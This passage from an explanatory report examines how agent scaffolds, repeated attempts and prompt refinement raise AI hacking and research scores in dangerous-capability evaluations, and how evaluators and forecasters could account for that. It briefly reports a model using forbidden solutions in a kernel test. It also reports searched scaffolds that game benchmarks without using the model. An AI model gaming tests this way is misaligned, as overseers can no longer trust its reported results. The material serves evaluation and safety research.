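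The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles from a contest for high school students. In each puzzle, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or file. Wei and colleagues removed 10 unsolvable puzzles and split the rest by difficulty into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They tried five methods:

| Method | What changes | When the attacker spends the computation | Result |
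|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing, the agent starts again | During the attack | Large gains that slow as attempts increase |
| More steps per attempt | The limit rises from 10 to as many as 30 | During the attack | Large gains, though agents often repeat one command |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model rewrites the task prompt | During the attack | The largest gain |
| Self-training | The model trains on 33 of its own successful attempts | Before the attack | Better scores on the test puzzles too |
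| Scaffold search | A meta-agent rewrites the scaffold, as in ADAS | Before the attack | Better scaffolds, but very noisy scores |

The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in one attempt, or about 21 puzzles. Within the budget, the attacker could raise that to at least 81%, or about 29 puzzles, a relative increase of more than 40%.

That comparison is between several attempts and a single attempt, so much of the gain comes from test-time scaling. Wei and colleagues also picked the best setting for each method by its score on the 36 test puzzles, which adds some selection bias, but luck in that choice can't explain a gain of eight puzzles. How much of the gain comes from extra computation hardly matters to an attacker, because a flag is either right or wrong, so the attacker knows which attempt worked and can ignore the others.

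The most practically important finding is that prompt refinement beat repeated attempts, although it adds only one model call per attempt. Refinement also beat independent attempts in Wang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. Developers often report pass@k for hacking tests as though it covered what a persistent attacker could do. Wei and colleagues list three such evaluations: OpenAI's for o3, with 12 attempts, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30, and a joint British and American one for o1, with 10. None of them let the model revise its prompt between attempts. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

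Scaffold search did less well because the attacker has to collect practice puzzles and score every candidate scaffold on them before the attack begins. With only eight hours of computation, it was better to spend the time on the target.

### Newer models and the Zero Energy range

Newer models have made puzzles of this kind too easy to be informative. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's own suite of narrow hacking tasks on every attempt. Each is estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. AISI used a simple agent scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that both understate what models can do, but it keeps them so that it can compare results over time.

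The institute now relies more on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and its performance was still rising at the token limit. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten.

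AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, at $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

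Both Astra models wrote and repaired their own tools during the attack, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges. With a weaker model, the scaffold's designer would have had to supply some of those tools. An attacker with a model like this may not need a specialised scaffold.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the designers intended. The result therefore shows that the models can attack a hardened network once they have a foothold, but the test didn't measure whether they could get past a security team monitoring the network.

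### The kernel test in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card

In the document on safety testing that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6, its system card, Anthropic reports one test under both a standard and an experimental scaffold. The model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation, and the test serves as a warning sign for automated AI research. Anthropic estimates how long an expert would need for a given speedup:

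| Speedup | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4× | About 1 hour of expert work |
| 190× | Opus 4.6, best result in the standard scaffold |
| 200× | About 8 hours of expert work |
| 300× | About 40 hours of expert work |
| 427× | Opus 4.6, best result in the experimental scaffold |

The scaffold raised the same model's result from just under a day's work to well over a week's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its tooling was limiting the model's performance. The company still concluded that the model fell below its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but called the case a "gray zone".

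The two figures are less comparable than they look because each is the best of several attempts. A fair comparison would give both scaffolds the same number of attempts and the same computation. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, which is a good reason to read the code behind any record speedup. But the decision depends on what the model can do in a good scaffold, so the higher figure matters more if the solution was legitimate.

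Since the model had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of improvements to scaffolds and tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then spoke to the five who disagreed with the majority. They had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the number who thought replacement likely or already possible fell to zero. The card describes no follow-up with the other 11, and rechecking only the five could lower that number but not raise it.

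In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions is breaking down. The survey supports that criticism because it asked people to guess the result of three months of elicitation, after one experimental scaffold had more than doubled a score.

Anthropic could have tried automating at least part of that elicitation. In another test in the same card, Opus 4.6 had to write a scaffold for Claude Haiku 3, a much weaker model. Opus 4.6 scored up to 0.975, above the 0.9 that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of expert work.

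### When fitting to the target is legitimate

Suppose a search produces a scaffold that breaks into one particular program and fails on all others. Its score on that program would greatly overstate general hacking ability, but the people who rely on the program would still be at risk. Fitting a scaffold to a task is an error in a dangerous-capability evaluation only if an attacker could not fit one to the real target in the same way.

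Whether an attacker can optimize a scaffold against a target depends mainly on feedback. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those that remember earlier attempts. Software that runs on the attacker's own computer is of the first kind. The attacker can try thousands of times in private, see at once whether an attempt worked, and rewrite the scaffold after each failure. An evaluator should do the same for such targets and report the share that the agent breaks at least once within the budget.

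The natural baseline in this case is the original scaffold with the whole budget spent on repeated attempts, because that may be all an attacker needs. The evaluator should also run the entire search again on each held-out task, rather than test the finished scaffold on it, because a real attacker would start a new search for each program. These tasks should be new to the search method's designers, who might otherwise have tuned the method to them.

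Leakage is still an error. The meta-agent may read everything an attacker could see, including the logs of its own failed attempts, but it may not read the reference solution or the location of a planted weakness, because no attacker gets those.

A live company network, by contrast, may lock accounts after a few wrong passwords or alert a security team, so the attacker may get only one good attempt. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can still study the target and practise on a copy. To match these conditions, evaluators can search for a scaffold on practice networks, freeze it and then run it once on each sealed network. They can repeat those runs to reduce noise, but should report the average, because an attacker with one attempt cannot pick the best of several. As baselines, they need the original scaffold, also with one attempt, and independently drafted scaffolds chosen on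 the same practice networks.

Feedback can also be slow because the result occurs in the physical world. An attacker who follows a model's advice on laboratory work may wait weeks to find out whether it was sound. In a test, a grader scores the same advice immediately. If a scaffold search uses those scores, it relies on information that the attacker lacks.

The Opus 4.6 card contains a simple version of this problem. On one long virology task, Anthropic reports a "max of 5" score of 0.79, against a threshold of 0.8. A user with no grader could not tell which of the five answers was best, so they would do about as well as the average answer. Reporting the maximum is a sensible precaution for ruling out danger, but it would be weak evidence that a novice could succeed. The same card counts a hacking puzzle as solved if one of 30 attempts works, but in that case an attacker can tell which attempt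 worked.

| | Clear feedback, many attempts | Slow or no feedback, few attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software the attacker can copy | A monitored network, laboratory work |
| What the search may fit | The target itself | Practice tasks only |
| Score to report | Share solved at least once within the budget | Average success in one attempt |
| Main baseline | Original scaffold, same budget in repeated attempts | Original scaffold and independent drafts, one attempt each |
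| Sealed tasks | New targets, each with its own search | New targets for a frozen scaffold |

Some evidence suggests that extra computation also helps less when feedback is poor. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that scores in software, mathematics and hacking kept rising with the token budget, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work.

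Many threats fall between the two columns. A criminal who wants money may not care which company pays. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into each of 60 similar networks, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Defenders who warn each other would lower that figure, but a 5% success rate is not reassuring when attempts are cheap. According to The Decoder, a range test with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 60 attempts with the open model would cost about $71.

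### What a success and a failure prove

If a scaffold search produces an agent that breaks into the target, and nobody leaked the answer, this shows that the model can do it with that scaffold at that cost. This holds even if the search was inefficient or the scaffold looks clumsy. Fresh runs are still necessary to find out whether the success rate is nearer 5% or 95%.

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A scaffold with a true success rate of 22% would still fail 12 times out of 12 about one time in twenty. There is also uncertainty about scaffolds the search never tried. Even if 50 independent drafts all truly fail, about 6% of the scaffolds this meta-agent would write from this prompt could still work. Another meta-agent, or a person with a new idea, could do better than either figure indicates.

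GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore do not establish the limit of its capability. Thesis9 reports the institute's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and that even the Astra results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This caution is reasonable, because no model completed the range called The Last Ones until it had at least 30 million tokens.

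The same applies to the tests that current models still fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any Elite challenges. The Elite scores show that Irregular's setup did not get either model to solve those challenges.

A failure is more informative if the score stopped rising long before the budget ran out, if a second team also failed, and if the same procedure recovers abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. METR recommends the last check. Together, these checks make it less likely that evaluators missed an easy improvement, but they can't rule it out.

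### A protocol for reporting searched scores

The following protocol combines METR's advice with the statistical lessons about scaffold search.

1. **Describe the attacker.** State whether the attacker can train the model or only send it requests, what feedback the target gives, how many attempts are possible and how much money is available. These facts decide which tasks the search may see and how to count a success.
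2. **Seal the test tasks.** Keep them where the meta-agent cannot reach them, as HarnessOpt-Bench does with a separate server. Choose the final scaffold on other tasks.
3. **Run simple controls on the same budget.** Give one control the original scaffold with extra attempts, if the threat allows them, and another a set of independently drafted scaffolds. Count the computation that the meta-agent uses to read logs.
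4. **Plot the score against the search budget.** Test the leading scaffold after, say, 10, 20 and 40 candidates, without showing those results to the search. Plot the computation per task separately.
5. **Rerun the winner and the original scaffold.** Use fresh runs, report a margin of error that includes the choice of tasks, and have someone read the winning code and the failed attempts.
6. **Add a safety margin.** Estimate how much further an attacker could get with more money or better methods, and compare the total with the threshold.

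For a safety decision, the highest reliable result counts, whichever method produced it, so the controls in the third step serve as more attempts at elicitation. Comparing the controls with the search also shows who could reach that score. If independent drafts do as well as a long search, almost anyone who can ask a model to write a scaffold can reach the same score.

The fourth step follows AISI's recommendation to report a curve, because a score that is still rising is only a lower bound. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on two of AISI's cyber ranges rose steadily each time the computation was multiplied, and found no plateau. Such curves show the effect of more computation per attempt, and the score may not rise as smoothly with the number of scaffolds tried.

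For the fifth step, METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities has a useful rule. If safety depends on a model being below a threshold, evaluators treat it as above the threshold unless repeated runs put the whole 95% interval below it, after correcting for having checked the results several times. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing runs only where the results are still uncertain.

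### An example near a threshold

In a hypothetical example that combines these steps, a company has decided to add strict protections if its model could get into at least half of a certain class of networks in one attempt. It searches among 40 scaffolds using practice networks, then tests on 100 sealed networks, with five fresh runs on each.

| Measurement | Average success in one attempt |
|---|---|
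| Searched scaffold, practice networks | 56% |
| Searched scaffold, sealed networks | 44% |
| Best of 40 independent drafts, sealed networks | 42% |
| Original scaffold, sealed networks | 37% |

The relevant estimate for this threat is 44%, because the attacker cannot search on the real network as was done to reach 56%, a figure above the threshold, on the practice networks. If about a third of the variance in single attempts is rerun noise, as in the earlier example with 89 tasks, the standard error is about 4.2 points and the 95% interval is 36% to 52%.

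The interval includes 50%, so under METR's rule the company has to gather more evidence or treat the model as above the threshold. More runs on the same networks would barely narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 networks. With about 200 sealed networks and the same average, the upper end would fall just below 50%.

The next step is to set the safety margin. Suppose the score on the sealed networks was 38% after 10 candidates, 41% after 20 and 44% after 40, a gain of 3 points per doubling. An attacker who could test 160 candidates might reach 50%, so the margin is 6 points and the best estimate is exactly at the threshold. Three measurements are weak evidence for that extrapolation, but ignoring the trend would mean assuming that attackers stop searching where the company did.

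The decision also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that the performance an attacker could reach is above the threshold, $M$ the cost of missing the danger and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Protections are worth adding when $qM > (1-q)F$, or

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add the protections whenever $q$ exceeds about 5%. Since $q$ is about 8% without the safety margin and 50% with it, the company should add them either way. If a missed danger is only five times as bad, the cutoff is about 17%, and the decision depends on the safety margin, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

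False alarms delay useful products, and strict limits on hacking help also keep defenders from using the model. If a company always used the 56% figure, it would sometimes restrict models that posed little of this risk, and its staff might learn to discount the warnings. METR suggests that when a model's score crosses the threshold on an early-warning test, the developer should first pause and build a better test before paying for expensive protections. It also warns that a developer under pressure might design the new test to get the result it wants.

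The result would be different for software that the attacker can copy. If the original scaffold solved 58% of such targets within ten attempts, the model would exceed a 50% threshold without a scaffold search.

### What the rules ask of elicitation

The July 2025 version of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the argument about feedback. It calls for signatories to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could realistically achieve, to test with scaffolds and tools like those the model will have once deployed, and to include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation.

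Company policies also account for what scaffolding can add to a model's capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for the best available scaffolds and treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told its evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker would gain from scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. Google DeepMind states in its 2025 framework that it tries to give its models suitable scaffolds, and it sets alert levels meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous.

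OpenAI has also applied the burden of proof in the way METR recommends. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it strengthened its safeguards. AISI's later tests on Zero Energy supported the rating.

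These documents give more guidance on how hard evaluators should try than on how they should compare and report the results. A developer could build one strong scaffold, publish one score and reasonably claim to have followed them. Readers would still not know whether the scaffold had seen the test tasks, how many others the developer had tried, or whether the score was still rising when the search stopped. A useful first addition would be to publish the standard and best-scaffold scores side by side, as Anthropic did for the kernel test, and to state the number of attempts and the computation behind each. This would take almost no extra work.

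## What this means for capability forecasts

Forecasters often plot each new model's best published score against the date and extend the line. If scaffolds improve along with models, the line mixes two kinds of progress. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, on the sudden improvement in coding agents around Christmas 2025. Scaffolds, further training and base models had all changed at about the same time, and Kaiser found the cause "a little hard to pin down". Forecasters still have to try to separate these factors, because they may not keep improving at the same rate.

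### How scaffolds bend a trend line

A developer has more reason to tune a scaffold for a new model than for one it released two years ago. The newest point on a chart may therefore come from a long scaffold search and the oldest from a single plain scaffold.

Leaderboard records also contain selection bias, which grows with the number of entries. In the earlier example of equally good scaffolds on the same 89 tasks, increasing the entries per model from five to 50 would raise the record by 3 points even if nothing had improved.

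A model's score can also rise after its release, as GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score did when OpenAI switched on two settings. If a forecaster plots the new score at the model's release date, the performance seems to have been available earlier than it was. If they plot it at the test date, the increase looks like progress in models. It is safest to record both dates.

In an invented example, a company releases four models six months apart. In the company's original scaffold, each model scores 10 points higher than the one before. But the company did no tuning for the first model, A, and then did more tuning for each new model.

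| Model | Original scaffold | Gain from tuning | Published score | Rerun in D's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 points | 30% | 42% |
| B | 40% | 2 points | 42% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 6 points | 56% | 62% |
| D | 60% | 12 points | 72% | 72% |

When the old models are rerun in D's scaffold, scores rise by a steady 10 points per release, which gives a forecast of 82% for the fifth model. The published scores appear to accelerate, rising by 12, 14 and then 16 points, and extending that pattern gives a forecast of 90%.

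With $S(M,H)$ for the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, the published gain from A to D splits into

$$S(M_D,H_D)-S(M_A,H_A) = \underbrace{S(M_D,H_A)-S(M_A,H_A)}_{\text{model: 30 points}} + \underbrace{S(M_D,H_D)-S(M_D,H_A)}_{\text{scaffold: 12 points}}.$$

This calculation needs only one extra measurement, the new model in the old scaffold, so it works even if the company has withdrawn the old models.

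In real reruns, a scaffold that a search found using model D may suit D better than A. If A reached only 34% in it, the gain from A to D would be 38 points in the new scaffold and 30 in the old one, and both figures would be correct. Giving each model its own search with the same budget removes D's advantage. This is also the better measurement for forecasting what people will be able to do with future models, because people will not keep using the original scaffold.

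Cost forecasts are even more sensitive to the scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that a model's efficiency on a benchmark can vary by a factor of 100 between scaffolds. In their data, scaffold choice explained more of the variation in performance for a given price than model choice did.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point gain may represent very different amounts of progress on a programming test and a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a common unit for comparing post-training enhancements. These are techniques for improving a model after its initial training, such as scaffolds, prompts, tools and further training on a small dataset. An enhancement's CEG is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training compute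 to get the same improvement without it.

To calculate it, researchers take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score without the enhancement, then its score $p^*$ with it. They next estimate the compute $C'$ that a model of the same family would need to reach $p^*$ unaided. Then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other people's results, so most of the figures are lower bounds. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second trained model picked one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 26. In another case, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using 200 times the compute had added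 20 points and the enhancement added 8, which gives a CEG of $200^{8/20} \approx 8$.

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5 on some benchmark, and many were above 20. The further training they required usually cost less than 1% of the original training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a CEG of 5 equals 21 months of growth in compute, and a CEG of 20 equals 39 months.

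It would be a mistake to shift a whole forecast by 21 months on this basis, because many enhancements help with only one kind of task, while more training helps with nearly everything. Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools gave it a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 20 in arithmetic but no gain in translation. A CEG can also be high only because extra training does little to improve scores on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark, and they consider some of the estimates in that group implausible. They also expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so forecasters shouldn't multiply the CEGs.

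The CEG works worst for scaffolds. A language model without any scaffold cannot run a command, so on most agent tasks no amount of training compute would let it match the scaffolded score, and $C'$ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues give a figure for only one of their three groups of scaffolding methods. It comes from short programming problems, where GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 by using LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions. They estimate that GPT-4 took 10 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was above 10. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single answer, and 80 attempts without the scaffold might have achieved some of the same gain. Comparing one agent scaffold with another, as they suggest for future work, would at least make $C'$ measurable.

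### METR's estimates of later gains

Setting a safety margin also requires a forecast of how much an existing model will improve before its next evaluation. METR (2024) tried to estimate this using 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its agents. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of them after its initial training, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%. METR then added tools, improved the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step while a separately trained model chose among them. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

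OpenAI's further training therefore improved performance about three times as much as METR's work on the agent, and about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. This suggests a small margin if outsiders can change only the scaffold, but a large one if they can steal the weights of a model that has had little further training. However, METR tried a limited set of techniques and expected substantial room for improvement to remain, so 8 points is a poor upper limit on the gain from better scaffolds. METR developed most of its improvements on GPT-4 before transferring them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and acknowledges that this may have exaggerated the gap between the models, the same distortion as in the invented example.

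METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR mostly measures it with two general scaffolds. ReAct repeats a cycle of acting and reading the result. Triframe has copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them before each step. Critics suspected that commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex would give longer horizons.

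METR (2026) tested this in February by comparing the scaffolds over many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex was probably no better and may have been worse. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its result. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models.

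This is good evidence that METR's plain scaffolds did not seriously understate the horizons of those two models, and it fits the earlier comparisons of coding scaffolds. But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. METR (2026) puts Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is 11 times the lower. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds makes a comparison more precise than this interval suggests, but not precise enough to detect small differences. Both models are also more than a year old, and METR compared only hand-built scaffolds.

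### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues dealt with the scaffold problem by making two forecasts, one for a simple scaffold and one for the best scaffolds in public use. Their method has two steps. They first predict a future model's Elo rating $z$ on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then predict its benchmark score $y$ from that rating:

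$$z = ct + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}},$$

where $t$ is the release date and the data determine $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$. The rating rises in a straight line, but the benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, because it cannot go above 100%. On older benchmarks with 38 models, this method predicted the scores of later leading models with a typical error of 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from the release date had an error of 12.5 points.

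The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in a scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large for models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in that scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Cybench is a collection of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which a score of 1 matches an expert.

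| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Results by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 74.4% in a simple scaffold, 80.9% in Anthropic's |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 76.5% within ten attempts |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | No directly comparable score |

Both SWE-bench results are for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Anthropic reported the higher one, and the lower one is from the benchmark's own leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent. The high forecast was 6 points too high, which is well within the method's usual error, while the low forecast was 20 points too low. Anthropic's Cybench result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeds both forecasts, but the comparison is unfair because the model had ten attempts at each challenge. METR now uses the RE-Bench tasks as part of its time-horizon measurements, which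 give a length of time instead of an average score.

Pimpale and colleagues had expected better elicitation to raise SWE-bench scores by 33 points in January 2026, but it raised them by about 6. They had warned that their method did not account for models trained to reason at length, which spend extra computation even in a simple scaffold. That omission probably explains much of the low forecast's error. Developers had also trained models to use tools, so a plain scaffold no longer lowered scores much.

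Uneven scaffolding may have distorted the high forecast. It combined simple-scaffold scores with leaderboard scores, and the scaffolds differed between data points. If the newer models had more of the highly tuned entries, the curve would be too steep. Faulty tasks in the benchmark could also have kept scores below the forecast.

The choice of scaffold changed the predicted date by about 22 months. Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation. A forecaster who chose the later date to be cautious would have relied on the less accurate forecast.

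### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Other recent comparisons also suggest that elaborate scaffolds help less as models improve. In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with a prompt of about 200 words and no prescribed workflow. The model gets a command line, sets its own time limits, edits its own memory and can check how much of its budget it has used. They argue that fixed rules support weaker models but restrict the strongest. *Freehand* reports that, on tasks from five domains, this scaffold scored higher than Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI did with their own companies' leading models. It did so in all 11 comparisons, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With lower-tier models, the companies' scaffolds did better.

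Freehand's result is evidence against complicated scaffolds for strong models, but it doesn't show that forecasters can ignore scaffolds. Changing the scaffold produced a 5-point gain, and Freehand also beat another minimal design that had only a command line but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits.

Studies of coding agents show the same pattern, with some exceptions. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models worked through 58 series of coding requests, and none of three other scaffolds outperformed mini-SWE-agent with any model. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that the companies' own scaffolds differed from a neutral one by only 1.25 points, in opposite directions for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But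 each model attempted only 80 tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better.

In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) looked at the models that gained and lost most in tests by the software company Ramp. In a generic scaffold, GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points, while the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder are almost level on a general index of model strength, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. A model may also depend on the scaffold its developer used in training.

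Training is the most likely reason some scaffold parts become unnecessary. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that training on coding tasks teaches models to recover from errors, choose what to try next and decide when to stop, all of which scaffolds used to handle. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used bracket-matching puzzles to test how much of a scaffold's work a model can learn to do itself. In the simple scaffold, a checker flagged a wrong symbol, and the model went back a fixed distance and tried again. A second model of the same size learned to do this without the checker and matched the scaffold's accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle. When the scaffold ran a longer search with a growing record of past steps, the second model was less accurate than the scaffold.

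On the other hand, stronger models may write better scaffolds, or do more with the tools they write. *RVLM-X* (2026) compares two ways of searching an image for details, a fixed procedure called ZoomEye and code the model writes for itself. With three older models, the fixed procedure added 5.0 to 8.3 points and model-written code lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.7. With three newer ones, model-written code added 4.3 to 10.3 points and the fixed procedure added at most 2.3. The newer models' code also ran more reliably.

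*Harness-Zero* (2026) replaces the fixed control program with a copy of the model, which reviews each step. On a chemistry benchmark, this method scored 1 point higher than a scaffold from Meta-Harness when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4 points higher when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 1 point lower than the scaffold with a weaker DeepSeek model and 12 points lower with a much weaker Qwen model.

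These results are compatible because a model that can write a reliable search program needs less help from a programmer but still needs a scaffold that lets it run that program. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that models will absorb the simpler parts of scaffolds while making more ambitious ones possible, and that tasks too long for the context window will always need some scaffold. Forecasters should therefore expect the benefit of a given hand-written scaffold to shrink on a fixed set of tasks, but new scaffolds may still bring large gains on harder ones. Even for a strong model like GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on whether the scaffold kept the model's reasoning.

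### Self-improvement through scaffolds

If models write better scaffolds, and better scaffolds make models more capable, the gains could build on one another. Suppose the first round of revision adds $g$ points of real ability and each later round adds $\rho$ times as much as the round before. For $\rho$ below 1, the total approaches

$$g + \rho g + \rho^2 g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-\rho}.$$

With a first gain of 4 points and $\rho = 0.5$, the total gain levels off at 8 points. It keeps growing indefinitely only if $\rho$ is at least 1. For that to happen, each new scaffold must improve the model's ability to write scaffolds enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The loop must also separate real gains from noise in the scores, and the gains must not come from using ever more computation on each task.

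*TransHarness* (2026) shows why further gains get harder on a fixed benchmark. If the current scaffold solves a share $p_0$ of the tasks, and a revision repairs a share $r$ of the failures but breaks a share $q$ of the successes, the change in the score is

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q.$$

A revision that repairs 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes adds 7.5 points when the score is 50%. At 80% it adds nothing, and at 90% it lowers the score by 2.5 points. For the score to keep rising, revisions must break a smaller and smaller share of successes. A benchmark with harder tasks would leave room for gains again, so a flat score near the top of one benchmark doesn't prove that self-improvement has stopped.

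The short sequences that researchers have tested provide little evidence about $\rho$. The two revisions in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment brought a small and uncertain average gain, and two noisy steps are too few to show whether gains are growing or shrinking. Their design also prevented this kind of compounding, because the models wrote every version through the same unchanged coding program, so a better game-playing scaffold could not help write the next one. The experiment tests whether models can revise scaffolds reliably, which is necessary but not sufficient for compounding.

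The Darwin Gödel Machine let improved agents modify themselves, and it gained more than the version with a fixed meta-agent. This is some evidence that better coding agents write better modifications, although the same tasks guided the search and measured the gain. Longer sequences of modifications have had mixed results. RRSI improved scores on other benchmarks over 20 to 40 rounds, but one series of AHE updates ended well below its starting score.

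A direct test would have the same model revise one scaffold many times, working half the time through the original scaffold and half through an improved one. If the improved scaffold doesn't lead to larger gains on new tasks with the same budget, then gains add up without compounding. Developers can also use successful runs from a good scaffold to train the next model. Those gains could compound too, but training changes the weights, so experiments with a fixed model cannot measure them. The AI researcher Lilian Weng, introducing an essay on the subject in July 2026, wrote that it is hard to forecast how far self-improvement will rely on scaffolds. The evidence so far supports that uncertainty more than it supports a runaway process or an early limit.

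### A gain shown only on the searched tasks

A scaffold found by automated search can raise a score while using the model less. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents rewrote other agents to improve their scores. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, almost every run ended with a fixed program that never called the model. On a mathematics benchmark, most runs answered some of the questions from patterns in the answer options alone. Capability forecasts should not count either gain as model progress.

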